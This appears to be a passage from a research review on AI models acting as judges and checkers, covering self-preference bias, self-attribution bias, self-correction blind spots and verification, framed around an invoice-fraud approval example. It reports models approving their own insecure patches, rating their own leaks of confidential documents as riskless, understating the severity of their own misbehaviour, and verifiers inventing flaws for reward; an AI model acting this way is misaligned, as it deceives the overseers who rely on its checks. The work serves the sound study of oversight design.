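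As a more thorough disguise, Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. The answers now differed mainly in what they claimed, and the judge picked the claim it agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this shared belief. Style still affected the three stronger judges, which were more likely to accept the other model's correct option when they had written the explanation for it themselves.

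A model can be recognised from its choices alone. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and had each model select 20, repeating the task 30 times. Although the models wrote no text of their own, a simple classifier matched a selection to the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

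The same problem would arise if the accounts-payable company had a third model reword every proposal before the checker saw it. If the maker argued that the change of bank details must be genuine because the notice quoted the correct order number, the reworded proposal would contain the same argument. A checker with the same weights would probably accept it for the same reasons the maker did. The third model couldn't leave the argument out, because the checker is supposed to examine it.

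### Familiarity

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which describes how unlikely a model finds a text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token, based on everything before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, as though it had faced four equally likely options each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens it considered likely.

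Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether this explains self-preference. They used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. GPT-4 was the most biased towards its own answers of the eight judge models. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

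Wataoka and colleagues then compared judges' choices with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. They used people's votes as a baseline, since text with low perplexity may also be better. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. All the judges had lower average perplexity on their own text. At the same difference in perplexity, however, four of the six chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. In those four, low perplexity therefore seems to explain self-preference without the judge having to recognise its own text.

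The test left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities. The six open models it included were weak by current standards. Newer Llama models also relied on perplexity more than people did, but the data contained none of their own answers, so the researchers could not repeat the key comparison with these models.

Perplexity explained less in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which examined judges comparing answers in different languages. The correlation between preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, a judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

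Familiarity may grow with model size. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, while models read text presented as their own earlier replies. All five models in the main comparison were less uncertain when they had written the text themselves. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, equivalent to 10% to 33% fewer options for each token. A model might use this drop in uncertainty to recognise its own text, which would make familiarity and recognition hard to separate.

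Chae and colleagues offer evidence against familiarity as the cause of self-preference. Their ten models scored all 300 selections of story ingredients without being told who had made them. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, they found an average self-preference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They argue that judges should have favoured their own characteristic selections if familiarity caused self-preference. But every selection used sentences from the same list, so a judge's own selection did not necessarily have lower perplexity than the others. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a preference for familiar choices than against Wataoka's perplexity explanation.

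If judges favour familiar text, they should also favour text from related models. Models with similar training data and methods assign similar probabilities to the same text, so an answer from one should have low perplexity for the other. This could explain the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. The same preference would also help a fraudster who used the company's own model to write the false notice, because the wording would have low perplexity for the checker.

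### Changing the judge

Removing the author's name does not make a text less familiar to the judge, but using a judge from another model family should. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the benefit. Mahbub and Feng also recommend against letting a model judge its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which the text has low perplexity, but they did not test this.

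A judge from a different model family also has to judge well. Pombal and colleagues found that their panel of five model families reduced self-preference more because of the judges' quality than because of their diversity. A company that replaced a strong checker with a weak one from another developer might reduce favouritism but still approve more bad payments.

Changing the instructions is easier than changing the model. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on separate dimensions of quality instead of giving one overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. In Pombal's experiments, raising the reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval's instruction-following tasks.

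### Stated labels

Labels can affect a judge even if it can't recognise its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries fell from 73% to 32%, so it favoured the other summaries, which now carried its name. On CNN/DailyMail, its preference fell only from 94% to 89%, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset.

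A label such as "GPT-4" also carries a reputation, so Chae and colleagues used labels that named no model. They paired a selection made by a judge with one made by another model, using pairs that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection separately, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as from "another language model".

The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The selection's true source had no significant effect. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their earlier, unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, GPT-5.5 only lowered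 them for "other" work, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels.

The effect of labels varies by task. Telling judges the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' medical experiment, and explicit labels barely change models' ratings of code patches. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals scored out of 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

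Hiding the label from the checker removes this source of bias and has almost no drawbacks. A payment system still has to record who proposed each payment to enforce separation of duty, but the program that enforces the rule can read that record without showing it to the checker.

A company could go further and tell the checker that another model wrote every proposal, but it's unclear whether this would improve the checks. Eight of Chae's ten judges gave lower scores under that label than with no label. The selections had no right answers, though, so the experiment can't show whether the judges would catch more faults or just reject more good work. Another reason for caution is that judges gave higher feasibility scores under the "other" label than under the "own" label.

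## How lenient a model is toward actions in its own conversation

Hiding the author's name from a checker achieves little if the conversation shows who proposed the action. Chat software marks each turn as the user's or the model's, so the model receives a payment proposed in one of its own turns as something it has already said, even if no separate label names the author.

Self-attribution bias is the leniency a model can show toward an action because it appears in the model's own conversation. The same action is judged each time, so differences in quality or style can't explain a change in the verdict, as they could when a model shows self-preference between rival texts.

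### Three formats for one request

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate actions in three formats. In the same-turn format, the model produces an action and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the action is in an earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context format, the baseline, the action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.

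The company in the invoice example could use any of these formats to check the £48,000 payment:

| Format | What the company sends | Where the proposed payment appears |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | "Here are an invoice, an order and a notice of new bank details. Propose a payment, then rate its fraud risk from 0 to 10 and say whether to approve it." | In the same reply as the verdict |
| Previous turn | First, "Here are an invoice, an order and a notice of new bank details. Propose a payment." After the reply, "Rate the fraud risk of the above payment from 0 to 10 and say whether to approve it." | In the model's earlier reply |
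| Fresh context | In a new conversation, "Here are an invoice, an order, a notice of new bank details and a proposed payment of £48,000 to the new account. Rate the payment's fraud risk from 0 to 10 and say whether to approve it." | In the user's message |

The checker has the same documents each time. The previous-turn format is tempting because the operator only has to ask a follow-up question. It can also be cheaper, since the operator can reuse stored computations from the conversation instead of having the model process the documents again.

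Two of the four main datasets involve code. In the first, models wrote patches for bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests, and rated the patches' correctness. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be plausible. For the second, they planted code comments that seemed to come from the maintainers and encouraged something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches that followed the planted comment. Models then rated each patch's security risk or decided whether to approve it.

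The other two datasets involve tool use. One has 200 written scenarios of a model working on a computer, half of them with phishing or scam emails. In the other, an assistant threatened with replacement handles a company's email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. The researchers report testing ten models but name eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two of GPT-OSS.

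For each action *i*, the shift in the rating is

Δ(*i*) = *r*(*i*, own conversation) − *r*(*i*, fresh context).

A positive shift means leniency when the model rates correctness, and a negative shift means leniency when it rates risk.

### How far the verdicts moved

Every model showed the bias on at least one task, but not on all of them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. How many extra errors such an increase causes depends on the original error rate. If the company's checker missed 10% of the 50 bad payments in a fresh context, 5 would run. If the same factor applied, it would miss 50% in the maker's conversation, and 25 would run.

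In the correctness task, tests show which patches work, so Khullar and colleagues could measure how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random ratings give 0.5.

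On-policy, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ignoring ties, the judge ranked the failing patch above the passing one in about 1% of pairs in a fresh context, 8% in the previous-turn format and 11% in the same-turn format. AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

AUROC can understate the damage because it depends only on the order of the ratings. If a format change raised every rating by two points, AUROC would stay the same, but a company that approves everything rated 7 or above would approve more bad patches.

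It is unclear which model these numbers describe. The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but the figure caption describes code written by GPT-5, with GPT-5 as the on-policy judge and Claude Sonnet 4 as the off-policy judge. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 compares formats within the on-policy test, so it doesn't depend on which account is right. If the caption is right, the comparison between on-policy and off-policy results is weaker because the judge also changes.

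Some verdicts reversed completely. In the simulated company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times less common. A small average bias could hide such cases, and a checker that occasionally gives an obvious fraud a risk score of 0 will approve that fraud whatever threshold the company sets.

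Same-turn judging gave the lower AUROC, but approvals of insecure patches rose most in the previous-turn format, so neither own-conversation format was consistently worse.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own and one another's patches, with each patch placed in the judge's earlier turn. Ratings usually rose much more when the judge had actually written the patch (on-policy), and often barely changed when it had not. If the wording of the previous-turn request had simply encouraged leniency, ratings should have risen whoever wrote the patch.

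The researchers infer that models recognise their own actions, but they don't know how. The familiarity of a model's own earlier replies might be enough to affect a verdict, even if the model couldn't identify them as its own.

This bias is easy to miss because developers often test a checker on a fixed set of examples. On other models' patches, AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, as good as in a fresh context. A developer who saw only those figures would conclude that the cheaper follow-up question worked just as well. The company would make the same mistake if it pasted a hundred invented frauds into the agent's earlier replies and used the ratings to set an approval threshold, because the agent could rate its own bad payments more leniently than the invented ones.

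Presenting fixed examples as a model's own can also bias its ratings. The 200 computer scenarios were all off-policy, but presenting the actions as the model's own shifted the risk ratings. In another off-policy test, on essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of ten models were harsher on average toward essays presented as their own. Gemma 3 27B rated these essays 2.42 points more harshly on a ten-point scale, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points more leniently. A test on fixed examples may therefore be misleading about even the direction of a checker's bias.

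### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

Stating who wrote a patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues presented identical insecure patches in a fresh context and either told the judge that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention authorship. A given judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch was in the model's own turn. A patch there may act as a commitment that the model tries to stay consistent with, whereas a statement about authorship is only a claim in the user's message.

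This result is closer than it seems to the label effect that Chae and colleagues found in their story-selection experiment. Their average gap of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a range from 0 to 10. The story selections also had no right answers, which left more room for a label to influence the score.

A label saying who gave an answer can matter more when a model is deciding whether to change its mind. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to stick to its first answer when it could see that answer. This tendency disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from another model. The model being tested then changed its mind 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden.

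Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do on the code-risk task and found no consistent effect on self-attribution bias. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, which they suggest may be because the interaction became more off-policy.

The researchers caution that their prompts and datasets were simple. They did not test long sessions with many turns, or sessions in which software had condensed the earlier turns to save space, so an accounts-payable agent that has worked through hundreds of invoices could be more or less biased than the models they tested. They also had few cases of models doing something seriously wrong of their own accord. In the computer-use tests, they left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action.

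### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct an error more often when it comes from someone else. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued from the end of the error, or in the user's message, which the model answered in a new reply.

The tasks were 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Another model then judged whether the final answer was correct. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

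blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in own reply) / *P*(correct | error in user's message).

A value of 0 means the error's position makes no difference. A value of 1 means the model never corrects an error in its own reply, even though it can correct the same error in a user's message. If the model never corrects the error in either place, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that lacked special training in reasoning. Their average accuracy was:

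| Task | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, followed by "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Two closed models had smaller blind spots, averaging 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot there was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

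The blind spot is a ratio, so it is a poor measure of how many errors go uncorrected. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 79% on the harder problems, but it was right only 38% of the time even when the error was in the user's message, so removing the blind spot would still leave most of those answers wrong.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. Tsui traces this to training data. Most examples in ordinary instruction datasets contain no such words, while the typical example contains 30 in one large reasoning dataset and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models already trained to reason had small blind spots, and some did slightly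 better when the error was in their own reply.

Tsui also altered the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Tsui averaged the difference between the activations in the two conditions to find a direction associated with the model's own turn. Subtracting this direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations raised its accuracy on school mathematics errors in its own reply from 2% to 26%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is evidence that a model's representation of whose turn it is helps determine whether it corrects an error, at least in the two small models Tsui tested this way.

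In the invoice example, suppose the notice came from an unfamiliar email address, but the agent writes, "The notice came from the supplier's usual address." In the own-reply version of the test, the agent would continue from that sentence, perhaps by proposing the payment. In the user-message version, the company would send the agent the documents with the message, "The notice came from the supplier's usual address. Should we pay the new account?" In the "Wait" version, the company's software would add "Wait" after the agent's sentence and let the agent continue.

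The own-reply version measures whether the model stops to correct itself without being asked to review what it wrote, so it is not really an approval check. This may explain why Tsui found a large effect with errors the model had not made, while Khullar's effect was usually weak off-policy. Khullar's judges were always explicitly asked for a rating, which gave them a reason to look for faults.

Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and put them in the user's message. Even there, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own mistakes, depending on the model and dataset. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model has the knowledge to catch.

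### When someone asks for an audit

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong result. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic, in 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each.

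In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these outside positions significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the claim. The best position raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B's rate in arithmetic rose from 17% to 70% when the claim was in the memory block. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, so repetition alone was not enough. Instructions to be suspicious did not help much either, and a warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

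Chen, Su and colleagues measured these gains on problems selected because the model had failed to correct the claim without an audit instruction, so the gains don't show how common the failure is. Some reasoning models had little room to improve, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time in a small test. Final answers also changed little, because models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in R1 models, which reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of school mathematics cases while leaving a planted error uncorrected in their reasoning. Silent correction is not enough for an approval system, because a checker that works out the right account number but doesn't reject the payment order with the wrong one still lets the money go to the wrong account.

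Recent models also understate the severity of their own misbehaviour. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), four models reported what they had done wrong and rated how severe it was. An outside judge rated 478 reported cases as medium or high, but the models had rated 474 of those as low. The models were fairly good at naming the type of misbehaviour. The judge differed from the models in more than its position in the conversation, so self-attribution bias may explain only part of the gap.

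### The case for a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues point out that a developer can avoid most of the failures they found by moving the action and its transcript into a new conversation. This requires one more session, in which the model has to process the documents again. For a £48,000 payment, the precaution is worth the extra processing even if the bias affects only a few verdicts.

A direct comparison of fresh and original sessions gives weaker support. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported faults that were real with the share of planted errors found. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be chance (*p* = 0.26). A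 second review in the original session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than a fresh one. Fresh reviews raised fewer false alarms than single reviews in the original session but found a similar share of the planted errors (27% against 28%).

This does not contradict Khullar's main result. The errors were planted, not made by the model during its work, and Khullar's effect was usually weak off-policy. The comparison also changed more than the session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) notes that the reviewer in the original session saw the original request, while the fresh reviewer did not. The fresh reviews were also in English, while the others were in Korean. Song excluded one of the three original-session runs because its records might not have been raw model output. Including that run would have made the advantage of a fresh session statistically significant.

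The wording of the fresh request matters too. Chen, Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B adopted a planted wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% when it came from outside. Telling the model to treat the stored memory as true and not verify it raised the second figure to 70%. A company could lose much of the benefit of a fresh context by telling the checker that the agent has already verified the bank details. The company should send the checker the invoice, order, notice and proposed payment, and leave out the agent's assurances.

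## Whether a model can find errors in its own reasoning

A fresh context removes one reason for leniency, but the checker still has to notice what is wrong. This can involve judging whether an answer is right, locating the mistake, and repairing it, though an approver strictly needs only the first ability. If the accounts-payable checker rejects the £48,000 payment, a person can work out which document was forged. In the loops that Microsoft and AWS describe, the maker also has to repair the proposal, which is easier if the checker has located the mistake.

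### Self-correction without outside help

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises an answer with no outside information about whether it is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this after several papers had reported large gains from it. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered the question again with the review in its prompt. It could go through this process twice. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 school math problems (GSM8K) and 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonSenseQA), and GPT-4 answered 200 of each.

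Some of the earlier papers had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran it with and without the key:

| Model and task | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
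| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If a model reviews only the answers that an answer key marks wrong, its accuracy can't fall, because it never gets a chance to change a right answer. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy will probably rise even if the reviews are worthless, since the model gets another guess whenever it is wrong.

Without the key, the result depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *u* the share of those that the review spoils, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it fixes, then

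new accuracy = *a* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics was 95.5% before the review, so the review had to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it made right answers wrong to keep accuracy from falling. Accuracy can therefore fall even when a model has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The wording of the review request also mattered. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 2 to report any serious problems, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 62% to 43.5% after one review. When they asked it to verify whether its answer was correct, accuracy fell only to 58%. With the second wording, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91%, or one question in 200. For the stronger models, there is better evidence that self-correction didn't help than that it lowered accuracy.

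Huang and colleagues also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. After nine responses, the copies were right on 83.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 76.7% for a single response. A majority vote among nine separate responses was right on 88.2%, so generating more responses to vote on helped more than having the copies criticise one another.

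### Locating and repairing mistakes

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 examples of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

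Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own reasoning, reached at most 24.7%. Asking about each step separately helped the models find more mistakes, but they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues had it replace the marked step with a different one and continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Replacing a random step corrected only 5% to 22%. PaLM 2 needed only a signal about where to try again, without an explanation of the mistake.

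On the task of tracking shuffled objects, going back to the marked step corrected 44% of wrong answers but spoiled 7% of right ones, even with a perfect signal. Tyen and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%.

### Why checking should be easier than solving

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding one, so it seems odd that finding a mistake should be the hard part of correcting it. In the Game of 24, players combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. To check it, a player does three calculations and confirms that it uses each number once. Finding it could require searching as many as 7,680 expressions, because there are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets.

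Many problems can be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. In graph colouring, the task is to colour each point in a network, using only a few colours, so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can be very hard, but a program can check one by looking at each connection once.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that much of the optimism about self-critique comes from the classical argument that checking a solution takes less work than finding one, and that this argument may not apply to language models. The argument assumes a program that follows a suitable procedure. If a language model instead produces answers by something closer to approximate retrieval from its training data, a task that is easy for such a program may not be easy for the model.

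A model that does reason could still check an answer by repeating the reasoning that produced it. If it misread the problem the first time, it may misread it again and take the matching result as confirmation. In the invoice example, comparing the invoice amount with the order is like checking a Game of 24 solution, but the checker has no quicker way than the maker had to find out whether the notice of new bank details is genuine.

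### Self-critique against a sound verifier

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, the model plans a sequence of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, and each move is legal only under certain conditions. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but disguises the names of the actions and objects.

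Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution and then check it in a separate query. If GPT-4 rejected the solution, it tried again with all its previous attempts and criticisms in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, a sound verifier (a program whose verdicts are always correct) checked each solution and pointed out the first error. The researchers also measured GPT-4's miss rate and false alarm rate on larger sets of proposed solutions.

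| Domain | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved with sound verifier | GPT-4's miss rate | GPT-4's false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4's miss rate was low, at 6.5%, because it rejected nearly everything. It approved 30 of 500 colourings, and 25 of those were wrong.

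GPT-4 sometimes failed to call an answer correct even when its own calculation showed that it was. When Stechly and colleagues gave it only correct Game of 24 expressions, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct.

A reliable verdict mattered more than detailed criticism. Stechly and colleagues also gave GPT-4 up to 25 attempts at each problem without feedback, and had the sound verifier pick out any correct solution. This solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the graph colourings, slightly more than 15 rounds with feedback did. In Blocksworld, however, feedback about the first error worked better, solving 87% of problems compared with 72% without feedback.

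### Checking by an explicit procedure

The Blocksworld result improved greatly when researchers told models how to check each move. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) used models from October 2024 and gave the checker the rules of the domain. For every move, the model had to look up the conditions, verify that they held, and write down the resulting positions of the blocks. A majority vote of five such critiques decided whether to accept the plan. On problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a perfect validator.

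Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the instructions and tested a single critique on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. About 56% of the first plans were correct.

| Instructions to the checker | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and three-step procedure for each move | 79.5% |
| Three-step procedure without the rules | 74.4% |
| "Verify each action", without the rules or the procedure | 64.0% |
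| Verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 57.5% |

The general request in the last row, which is the closest to what Huang and colleagues tried, produced almost no improvement. The full instructions made the model work through the same steps as a validation program. Bohnet and colleagues varied only the checker's instructions, so the results don't show whether a similar procedure would have improved the first plans.

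Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy also rose, from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve in Blocksworld. Most remaining errors were wrong plans that the checker approved, and it rarely rejected a correct plan. On the final test with up to seven blocks, Gemini reached 79.5% with a single self-critique per round and 92.7% with the perfect validator.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

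Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with known answers and training rewards the right ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to judge solutions. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. One version of each earned rewards for solving problems, and another earned rewards only for correctly judging its own solutions. All versions then judged solutions by a DeepSeek model:

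| Model size | Accuracy before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems improved their judgment little, if at all. In the largest model, it worked almost as well as training in judgment, so the gap between the two skills may not persist in bigger models. Training in judgment also taught the models to solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter version trained only to judge solved 38.4% of test problems, compared with 38.9% for the version trained to solve them, and the judge-trained version used about a quarter as many tokens.

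During this training, Chen, Wang and colleagues left out any problem on which all of the model's sampled answers were wrong, because such problems gave little useful signal. The model therefore practised on problems it could sometimes solve. Errors on those problems are also the easiest for a second instance to catch, since its own attempt may well come out differently. On the excluded problems, a second instance is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

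Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied trained self-verification to mathematical proofs. Before this training, their model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They trained it in three stages:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier learned to predict these scores and list the problems it found.
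2. A verifier could still earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the problems. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed problems are real and justify the score.
3. The model that writes proofs learned to add an assessment of its own proof. The quality of the proof determined 76% of its reward and the quality of the assessment 24%.

For a correctly formatted answer, the reward is

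*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can earn 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

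The final model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and checked each of them 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Human experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

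Repeated checks work well against errors that a model catches only occasionally. If each check has a 90% chance of missing a flaw, and the checks are independent, the chance that 64 checks all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the model never recognises a certain kind of flaw, repeating the check doesn't help.

### From competitions to open problems

Other systems combine the same roles without necessarily using DeepSeek's training method. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a verification and refinement pipeline that solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, significantly more than the models solved without it. Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a version of Gemini Deep Think in a cycle with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. It solved six of ten research problems in FirstProof, a benchmark whose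 human solutions were unpublished at the time.

Aletheia's record on open problems is more mixed. Google DeepMind tried AI on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recounts that AI screened the results in natural language before human experts evaluated them. The experts classed 13 conjectures as addressed, but eight of these already had solutions in the literature. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of the 200 candidate solutions graded correct or incorrect were "meaningfully correct". Some of the others may have been valid proofs of a trivial reading of the problem, so 93.5% isn't the verifier's error rate, but people still had to discard most of the candidates.

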